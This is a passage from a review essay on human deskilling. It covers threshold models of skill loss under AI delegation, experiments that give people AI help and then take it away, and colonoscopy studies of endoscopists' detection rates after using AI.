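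The comparison with rival equations is better evidence. For 27 patients, the data favoured a model in which skill depends on both earlier skill and earlier use over one in which it depends on earlier skill alone. The data favoured the second model for one patient and were inconclusive for the other 20. For use, the data favoured an S-shaped curve over a straight line in 38 patients and the straight line in two.

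The model predicts use much better than it predicts skill. When Hidaka and colleagues left out one measurement and predicted it from the rest, the average error for use was 0.09, compared with 0.26 for a prediction taken from randomly chosen patients. For skill, the errors were 0.16 and 0.22. The skill equation, which matters most for deskilling, is also hard to reconcile with the improvement in EXCITE's usual-care group. These results are correlations, and a patient whose arm is about to improve for some other reason may also use it more.

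Hidaka and colleagues also studied 45 patients whose therapy was delayed by a year, comparing each patient's equations before and after therapy. Only *c* changed significantly, rising from an average of 2.95 to 4.58 in the 22 patients for whom they could estimate it well both times (p = 0.041), so therapy raised use at a given level of skill. With the average values, predicted use for a patient with a skill of 0.5 would rise from about 0.32 to about 0.55 with no gain in skill. This agrees with the experiments on Taub's transfer package. However, the effect may not last, because patients followed for two years after therapy had a median *c* of only 2.20, compared with 3.90 for those followed for one year.

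These estimates leave it in doubt whether there is a threshold. In the long run, skill settles where use equals skill, which is where the S-curve crosses the diagonal on a graph of use against skill. Skill rises where the curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below. A steep S-curve can cross three times, in which case the top and bottom crossings are stable and the middle one is the threshold. Three crossings are possible only if the curve is steeper than the diagonal somewhere, which requires *c* to be greater than 4. For a patient with the median value of 2.20, the curve crosses only once, so there is no threshold.

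Hidaka and colleagues acknowledge that two stable states appear only at fairly large parameter values. Without them, therapy could still help in the model by moving the single crossing. With the delayed patients' averages in the equations, that crossing moves from about 0.14 before therapy to about 0.87 after. Judging by EXCITE's results, this is far too optimistic as a forecast, but it shows that a patient can improve a great deal even when there is no threshold.

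### When the substitute gets better

The same equations can illustrate what a better AI assistant might do. The numbers here are invented for the illustration and do not come from Hidaka and colleagues or from data on AI users. Suppose that a code reviewer's skill moves toward the share of reviews they do themselves, and that

use = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10 × skill − b)))

where *b* stands for how attractive the substitute is. For a stroke patient the substitute is the good arm, and for the reviewer it is the assistant, so *b* can be read as the assistant's quality.

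| Assistant's quality (b) | Low steady skill | Threshold | High steady skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 6.5 | below 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 7 | below 0.01 | none | none |

A reviewer with a skill of 0.7 is above the threshold at *b* = 5, so they do most reviews themselves and improve. Then the company buys a better assistant, and *b* rises to 6.5. The reviewer's skill hasn't changed, but the threshold is now about 0.77, so they start to rely on the assistant and get worse. The skilled steady state disappears when *b* passes about 6.8, so at *b* = 7 even an excellent reviewer eventually declines.

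A company that checked after a year or two could easily miss the decline at *b* = 7. Skill takes more than four times as long to fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as from 0.80 to 0.50, because at high skill the reviewer still does nearly enough reviews to stay in practice.

Once the reviewers have lost their skill, returning to the old assistant at *b* = 5 does not restore it, because their skill is now below the threshold of 0.5. Without training, they would recover only if the assistant were so bad that *b* fell below about 3.2. The company could also bring back the old assistant and train the reviewers past 0.5, after which ordinary work would rebuild the rest of their skill. Physicists call this kind of dependence on history hysteresis.

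These results depend on the 10 in the formula, which is more than four times the median of 2.20 that Hidaka and colleagues found for arms. With 2.20 instead, no value of *b* would produce a threshold, and better assistants would lower skill smoothly and reversibly. The illustration also assumes that people learn nothing from reviews they hand over and that they choose freely when to use the assistant.

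### Models of skill under AI use

Several models published in 2026 apply similar reasoning directly to AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) is the closest. It models a learner who hands some share of tasks to an AI and does the rest alone. The learner's skill grows through working alone and decays when the AI does the work. The learner delegates more when the AI's results are better than their own, and less when the AI's are worse.

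Huang and Vishnoi prove that the learner ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each state. At their default rate of forgetting, an AI half as good as a perfect performer puts the balance point on this curve at a skill of 0.5 with a third of tasks delegated. For an AI at 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 with a ninth delegated. A better AI therefore leaves more people unskilled, as in the illustration, but in this model some starting points still lead to full skill as long as the AI is imperfect.

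The split disappears if the share of delegated tasks is fixed. A learner who always delegates 20% of tasks ends up with about two thirds of full skill, whatever their starting point. The threshold arises because people adjust how much they rely on the AI based on results, so it may not exist in a workplace where the employer decides which tasks go to the AI.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI can gain from using it at first, but eventually does worse than if they had never had it. This follows almost directly from their model's assumptions that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect and that the AI never does. If the AI were better than the person could ever become, the person would still lose unassisted skill, but their assisted performance wouldn't necessarily be worse in the long run.

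*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulates a population whose members delegate more to AI as it overtakes them and as their peers delegate. It scores AI capability from 0 to 1. Average human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, then drops to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. In the simulation, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline.

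The evidence for these numbers is thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and flying, using one observed decline in each. They acknowledge that these fits have zero degrees of freedom, so the model would have matched any decline. They also fit the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries. That fit is close, but it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and many other things that affect schools changed over the same two decades.

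They also conclude that the loss is nearly irreversible, because people with almost no skill learn very slowly. Their learning equation doesn't support this. If people work without AI, someone starting from zero reaches half of full skill in only about twice the time it takes someone starting from a tenth of full skill. People in the model stay trapped because they keep delegating.

A third model suggests that thresholds may be weaker than simple equations imply. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates thousands of workers who copy whichever way of working seems more successful. Their skill rises when they work alone and falls when they use AI. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce it, because it is all fairly similar. The model has two stable states only if the effect of fading skill outweighs the effect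 of this loss of originality.

When Frigerio and colleagues treat everyone as having the average skill, the population switches to AI once the benefit of using it passes about 0.92 and does not switch back until the benefit falls to about 0.33. When they track each worker separately, the switching points are about 0.96 and 0.79. The gap is narrower because people who still work alone stay in practice, so their work remains good even as average skill falls and they have less reason to switch to AI. If people change their way of working slowly enough relative to how fast skills change, the threshold disappears. The population can then divide into experts and people who depend on AI, even though its average skill looks the same as that of a population of middling workers.

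Other work fits the idea of a threshold less well. In the model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI assistance replaces effort, and more assistance shifts the whole long-run distribution of skill downward, with no threshold separating two outcomes. Skill also need not fall when people get a cognitive substitute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators improved at arithmetic operations and problem-solving. Presumably the students kept practising, and the calculator may have left more time for the harder parts. An equation in which skill depends only on unaided use would not have predicted this improvement.

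When Huang and Vishnoi model learners who study the AI's answers, the bad outcome is partial skill instead of none, but both outcomes remain possible. Frigerio and colleagues find that the threshold disappears if people keep enough skill while using AI. With their main settings, and with skills and working habits changing at similar speeds, about 47% of full skill would be enough. Assistants that keep their users practising could therefore remove the threshold as well as slow the loss of skill.

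### What would have to be measured

The models mostly predict the same possible outcomes because they share assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that those outcomes occur. Before concluding that code review or diagnosis has a threshold, researchers would need to measure at least how fast the skill fades without practice and how steeply people's choice to work alone depends on their skill. The second matters more for the threshold, but researchers have studied it less. If good and mediocre reviewers use the assistant about equally, perhaps because their employer tells them to, there is no feedback loop.

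To collect the data, Huang and Vishnoi describe a study in which researchers would record which tasks each person delegates, regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do alone, and run the AI alone on comparable tasks. From this they could estimate each person's skill and reliance over time and calculate where the boundary should be. The model predicts that people who start on opposite sides of it will move apart and that people on the same side will end up alike. If everyone drifted to the same level, the model would be wrong.

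Finding one group of experts and another of dependent users would not show that there is a threshold, because Frigerio and colleagues get the same pattern when the threshold has vanished. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, and preferably change their skill or reliance by experiment, since people who rely on AI may differ in other ways.

They would also have to work quickly. The models mostly assume that the AI's ability stays fixed while people settle into a steady state, but code-reviewing assistants improved greatly within five months in the test by Yang, He and colleagues. Frigerio and colleagues take the half-life of an unpractised cognitive skill to be weeks to months. If that is roughly right, assistants are changing about as fast as the skills are, and an estimate of the boundary could be out of date within about six months.

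The test that Han and colleagues proposed for stroke patients would also work for code reviewers. A company could train reviewers without the assistant, give it back, and record how often they look for bugs before reading the assistant's list. After two months without further training, the company would measure this again, along with how well they review unassisted. If there is a threshold, reviewers who finished training above it should be doing more of the work themselves than they did just after training, and those who finished below it should be doing less.

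## Experiments that give people AI help and then take it away

To test any of these models, researchers need to know how well people work once the assistant is gone. Several experiments have measured this over a single session. Researchers gave a randomly chosen part of the group an AI assistant for a while, took it away, and then gave everyone the same test. In most of these experiments, the people who had been given the assistant did worse. The cause is harder to identify, because a low score can mean that someone lost a skill, never learned it, or stopped trying.

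### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments online with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step problems. About half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems.

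People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems on average, compared with 74% for the control group. The assistant group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. Everyone received a flat fee, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that a person has stopped trying, regardless of ability.

This result has a selection problem. The researchers wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That rule removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group, but people equally bad at them in the assistant group could stay in by copying three answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with the assistant, so the experiment compared nearly all of the assistant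 group with the better three quarters of the controls. If every excluded person had solved none of the test problems, the full groups would have averaged about 55% for people who had used the assistant and 54% for the controls. That assumption is extreme, but selection alone could account for the whole difference.

Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The controls also got a sidebar, containing worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost the assistant. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for controls, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). They skipped 10%, compared with 7% for controls,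 which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The gap in solving was therefore 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the smaller figure deserves more trust because the groups were comparable. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was similar, with assistant users solving 78% and controls 85%.

The last experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, the American university entrance test. A typical question gives two short texts that disagree about whether esports are sports, and asks how one writer would respond to the other. The 201 participants answered one question alone, then five either with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. Participants who had used GPT-5 solved 76% of the final three questions and skipped 8%,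 compared with 89% and 1% for the control group. Both differences are statistically significant.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | Assistant | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions, second version | Assistant | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading | Assistant | 76% | 8% | 83% |
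| | Control | 89% | 1% | 90% |

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so part of each gap in solving comes from the gap in skipping. The last column leaves out skipped problems, using a rough calculation from the published averages. The people who had used the assistant still did worse on the problems they attempted, so skipping does not fully explain the gap. But people who have stopped trying can also answer carelessly instead of skipping.

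The controls also had more practice. In the second version, they worked through 11 fraction problems themselves and saw the solution whenever they got one wrong, while many people in the other group copied answers. One of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes standards for such experiments and says the final test should use new problems, because a repeated one may only measure memory. Trattner also points out that scoring below a group that practised does not show that people lost a skill, since they may only have missed a chance to improve.

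In the study, people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the first three problems. But the first three problems each took one step, whereas two of the three test problems took two or three. Because the test was harder, the lower score isn't evidence of a lost skill either.

Missed practice explains the reading result less well, because adults are unlikely to become much better readers over five questions, though they may get used to the type of question. Of the three experiments, the reading one therefore gives the best reason to think that people were trying less.

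### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of group | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| For direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | | 77% | 7% |

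People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had an assistant, and nearly all the harm was among those who asked for answers. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be causal. The groups had similar scores on three problems at the start, but those problems were too easy to distinguish competent people from very good ones.

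The people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the controls, although both groups worked alone. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were presumably already better at fractions or more interested in them. Such differences could also explain why the people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. To find out, researchers would have to assign hints and answers at random, which a trial in school mathematics came close to doing.

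### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to code review. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and fetching records and handling missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Afterwards, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on finding errors in code, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

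The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance. However, everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 engineers without it ran out of time.

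The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical engineer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical engineer who had it. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning material that the quiz covered. Failure seems to have been useful practice for these programmers, perhaps because they could usually fix an error within minutes, whereas a stroke patient who knocks over a glass is likely to be discouraged from trying again.

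This is a small case of never-skilling in people who were already good at their job. It isn't deskilling, because nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
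| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The engineers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the controls and took only a little longer than those who had the assistant write everything. The two who asked about the code afterwards did even better, but two people are too few to base advice on. The engineers again chose how to work, so the way they used the assistant may not explain their scores. For example, the four who kept asking it to debug were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have asked because they were lost. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting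 it made no noticeable difference to the quiz score, so working more slowly does not seem to be enough to improve learning.

The conditions probably encouraged people to hand over the work to the AI. The engineers earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could, although they knew a quiz would follow. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that someone who needed the library for a real job would have more reason to learn it. But they expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which require far less from the programmer than a chat assistant does.

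In their pilot studies on the first recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues, who also recruited online, asked people not to use other tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. These measures would not stop someone from using a chatbot in another window, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

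An experiment with students suggests that the gap can last at least two days. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three exercises in the language C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%. They then did worse on questions about the exercises and general programming concepts, scoring 41% against 53%, and 39% against 52% on the same questions 48 hours later. These questions tested recall, so they don't show whether the students could have written the code alone.

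### Puzzles with a price on help

In most of these experiments people choose how much help to take, so it is hard to separate the effect of the help from differences between the people who take more and those who take less. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence that choice by charging for help.

The 124 participants solved puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following five logical rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which all but 42 of them could get help, and then alone again. The help came from a button that stood in for an AI assistant. Each click showed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

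People with the cheaper help clicked an average of 6.7 times, twice as often as people with the more expensive help. The difference is in the expected direction, but individuals varied so much that it passes only a lenient test, a one-sided p-value below 0.10. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

People who asked for help did worse afterwards, placing 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final period, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. This comparison isn't randomised, and people who struggle with puzzles may be more likely to ask for help. The fair comparison is between the groups as Wu and colleagues assigned them. From the first period to the last, speed rose by 1.95 correct objects per minute in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order fits the idea that help displaces practice,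 but the difference between no help and cheap help again passes only the lenient test. All three groups improved on average, so these results show no sign of people losing a skill.

In the final period, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help and 87 for the expensive-help group. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues paid for each correct answer in this period. People who had stopped trying would presumably have answered quickly and got the puzzles wrong, so the cheap-help group's slower but equally accurate work looks more like a lack of practice than a lack of effort.

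The number of clicks did not predict how much a person improved, once the researchers allowed for initial ability. The share of time a person spent working on a puzzle before the first click weakly predicted improvement (the 95% interval for the effect starts barely above zero). Asking for help after thinking about a puzzle may do little to hinder improvement, but people chose when to click, so another experiment would need to test this.

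### An experiment in which the assistant helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. In a supervised session, they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Half the students could use any AI tool, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also preferred the essays these students wrote then without help.

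One likely reason is that the students had a motive to learn. Contractor and Reyes told them that learning was the main task and paid them partly by performance. The programmers earned the same no matter what they learned, and they tried to finish quickly. Most students asked the AI to explain things, and only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work. A week later, the essays of that 9% had lost their advantage.

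The tasks also differed, and this may matter more. Students who let the AI help with the essay had more time for reading, and the test asked about the facts and ideas in the reading. In the fraction experiments, the assistant did the same work that the test later measured. An assistant seems least likely to do harm when it takes over a part of the work that the test doesn't measure. For a code reviewer, help writing up comments might be harmless even if help finding the bug is not.

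### Whether giving up sooner is learned non-use

A person who skips a fraction problem they could have solved looks a little like a stroke patient who does not use an arm that still works. In both cases, a substitute has been giving quick rewards. However, Liu and colleagues do not use the term "learned non-use", and the mechanism they propose differs from Taub's.

People in the clinic become less inclined to try after trying and failing, but nobody had to fail in the fraction experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up sooner, though the experiments tested neither. After getting answers in seconds, people may expect problems to take seconds, so working one out by hand seems like more effort than it used to. Or people who don't work alone may never learn what they are capable of. This second idea is close to Taub's, since his monkeys also never discovered that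 the arm worked again.

The comparison also fails when the substitute is taken away. Taub's monkeys began to use the numb arm within hours of having the good one restrained. Taking away the assistant is the equivalent of that restraint, but people responded by skipping more problems. This may be because a monkey with its good arm restrained has to use the other one to eat, while a participant on a flat fee finishes sooner by skipping. Skipping in these experiments may therefore measure how willing people are to do work that earns them nothing extra. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Learned non-use can last for years, but three test problems are too few to show whether the participants' reluctance would have worn off by the tenth.

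Paying people for correct answers would help to show whether those who had the assistant score lower because they lack the skill or because they aren't trying. After removing the assistant, researchers could pay a random half of each group for every correct answer and give the other half a flat fee. If the people who had the assistant can do the problems but aren't trying, payment should raise their scores more than the controls' scores, and the gap should close. If they lack the skill, most of the gap should remain. The problems would have to be hard enough that the controls cannot get nearly everything right, or the gap would close merely because the controls had no room to improve.

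Money might not be enough for someone who wrongly believes they can't do fractions, so it would be worth adding a group with no skip button and a minimum time on each problem. This is closer to what clinicians do when they ask a patient to try their best with the weak arm.

If a gap remained, researchers would still need to know whether former AI users had lost the skill or never developed it. Trattner recommends including a group that spends the practice period on something unrelated. If former AI users did as well as this group but worse than the people who had practised, they would have missed out on learning. If they did worse than this group, the assistant would seem to have harmed them, and equally hard tests before and after could show whether they had got worse.

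In the experiments that paid a flat fee, people did worse after using the assistant. When pay depended on correct answers or good performance, they were slower but just as accurate in one experiment and did better in another. This pattern would fit if much of the harm came from people making less effort. But the evidence is weak, because no experiment described here assigned the type of payment at random, and the experiments also differed in the task, the participants and the kind of help.

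Even if paying participants closed the gap, that would not quite establish learned non-use, because a stroke patient neglects the weak arm while the good one is available. The researchers would also have to give the assistant back and record who attempts a problem before asking it for help. For now, "reduced persistence", the term Liu and colleagues use, is the safer description, although even that reduction was not statistically significant for the group as a whole in the better of the two fraction experiments.

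### Short sessions and few experts

People used the assistant for well under an hour in the experiments with fractions, reading, puzzles and Trio. Some researchers have tested people much later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. The trial shows that an effect on learning can last, but not what happens to someone who uses an assistant every day for years. The effects could add up, or people could learn to use the assistant better.

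Evidence on longer use is observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows students on a commercial learning platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced the time they spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. The study had no control over who used AI, so it relied on differences in how easily a chatbot can answer each problem and in whether tests were supervised.

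The short experiments are nearly useless for studying deskilling in established experts, because a programmer who has debugged for ten years will not forget how in 35 minutes. An experiment on deskilling would need to withhold the assistant from some experts for months, and few employers would agree to that.

Evidence on skilled people is sparse and mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to learn from the drafts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan's summary, signs of reliance on AI during practice were associated with smaller skill gains among people who used it as a substitute for practice, but not among those who used it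 alongside their own work. The study was observational, as was the best-known study of experienced professionals, which concerns colonoscopy.

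## Observations and surveys of people at work: doctors, pilots and service staff

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems can mark anything in the camera's video that looks like a polyp, and across 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

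### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection system in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

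The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

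A skill seems unlikely to fade this quickly from disuse, and the endoscopists were still practising. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI, only 18% fewer than in the earlier period. If the AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how carefully they looked than what they were able to see. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the AI left doctors less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to learned non-use than to the deskilling in the paper's title.

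### Patients, workload and effort

The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for bowel cancer. The centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have differed from the earlier patients in unrecorded ways. The second group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from everyone else. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern and adds that it is unclear whether every patient in the second group was assigned to it by randomisation.

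The doctors were also busier. Counting the AI days, they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. If they hurried, they would have missed more. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to show whether they hurried.

Results from the days with AI also suggest that something other than reliance lowered detection. With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance. But in an earlier randomised trial this system raised detection by about a fifth, and the same gain here would have brought the rate to about 34%. If the doctors had stopped trying only when the AI was off, detection should have been high on the days with AI. Detection would be low on both kinds of day if the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had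 less time. This evidence is not decisive, because reliance could also make a doctor careless while the AI is running, and the AI cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI affects how much effort people make. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter about Budzyń and colleagues' study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign explanation: doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps may put their attention into other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera covers the whole lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the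 study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

The study's other outcomes did not decline significantly. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but it is weaker evidence against one than it seems. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which matches the relative fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the endoscopists found so few that the true figure could have changed by almost half in either direction.

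The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women account for about two thirds of the drop in detections, by a rough calculation from these figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the centres with the highest initial rates may have fallen furthest because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The same could be true of these five women. But regression to the mean would not explain why the whole group got worse, unless the group as a whole had an unusually good autumn.

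Budzyń and two of his co-authors seem right to describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses. They do so in a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, where they also call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each period. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

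| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for larger polyps, so only the changes within each row can be compared. The last two columns also cover the same months in the Polish row, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the AI altogether.

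The experienced Norwegian endoscopists did about as well after using the AI as before. The less experienced ones found more polyps while they had it, but they do not seem to have learned much from it. Their final detection rate of 36.3% was higher than at the start mostly because of who was doing the colonoscopies by then. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and those three had below-average detection rates from the start. The gain almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for differences between endoscopists. Few other studies have looked for a lasting gain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, notes that none of its trials tested people afterwards without the AI.

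The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that its effect on unassisted work may wear off once it is gone. If the Polish doctors had only fallen into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, a few weeks without it might have broken the habit. The Norwegian trial could have missed such a recovery because it averaged results over the whole final phase, about 174 colonoscopies per experienced endoscopist.

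The trial is also a weak test of whether reliance does harm, because the experienced Norwegians may not have relied on the AI much. It did not help them find more polyps, and some endoscopists found its sound alerts disturbing. The trial's outcome measure also left out the smallest polyps, which make up much of the extra detection with AI. Six people is also a small sample, and the confidence interval for the experienced group still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

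A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design, because its endoscopists had AI in some rooms and not in others. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one hospital over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues object that people's skills can change for other reasons over three years, so these endoscopists might have improved more without the AI.

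A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI, which would make the two groups less alike than the researchers intended.

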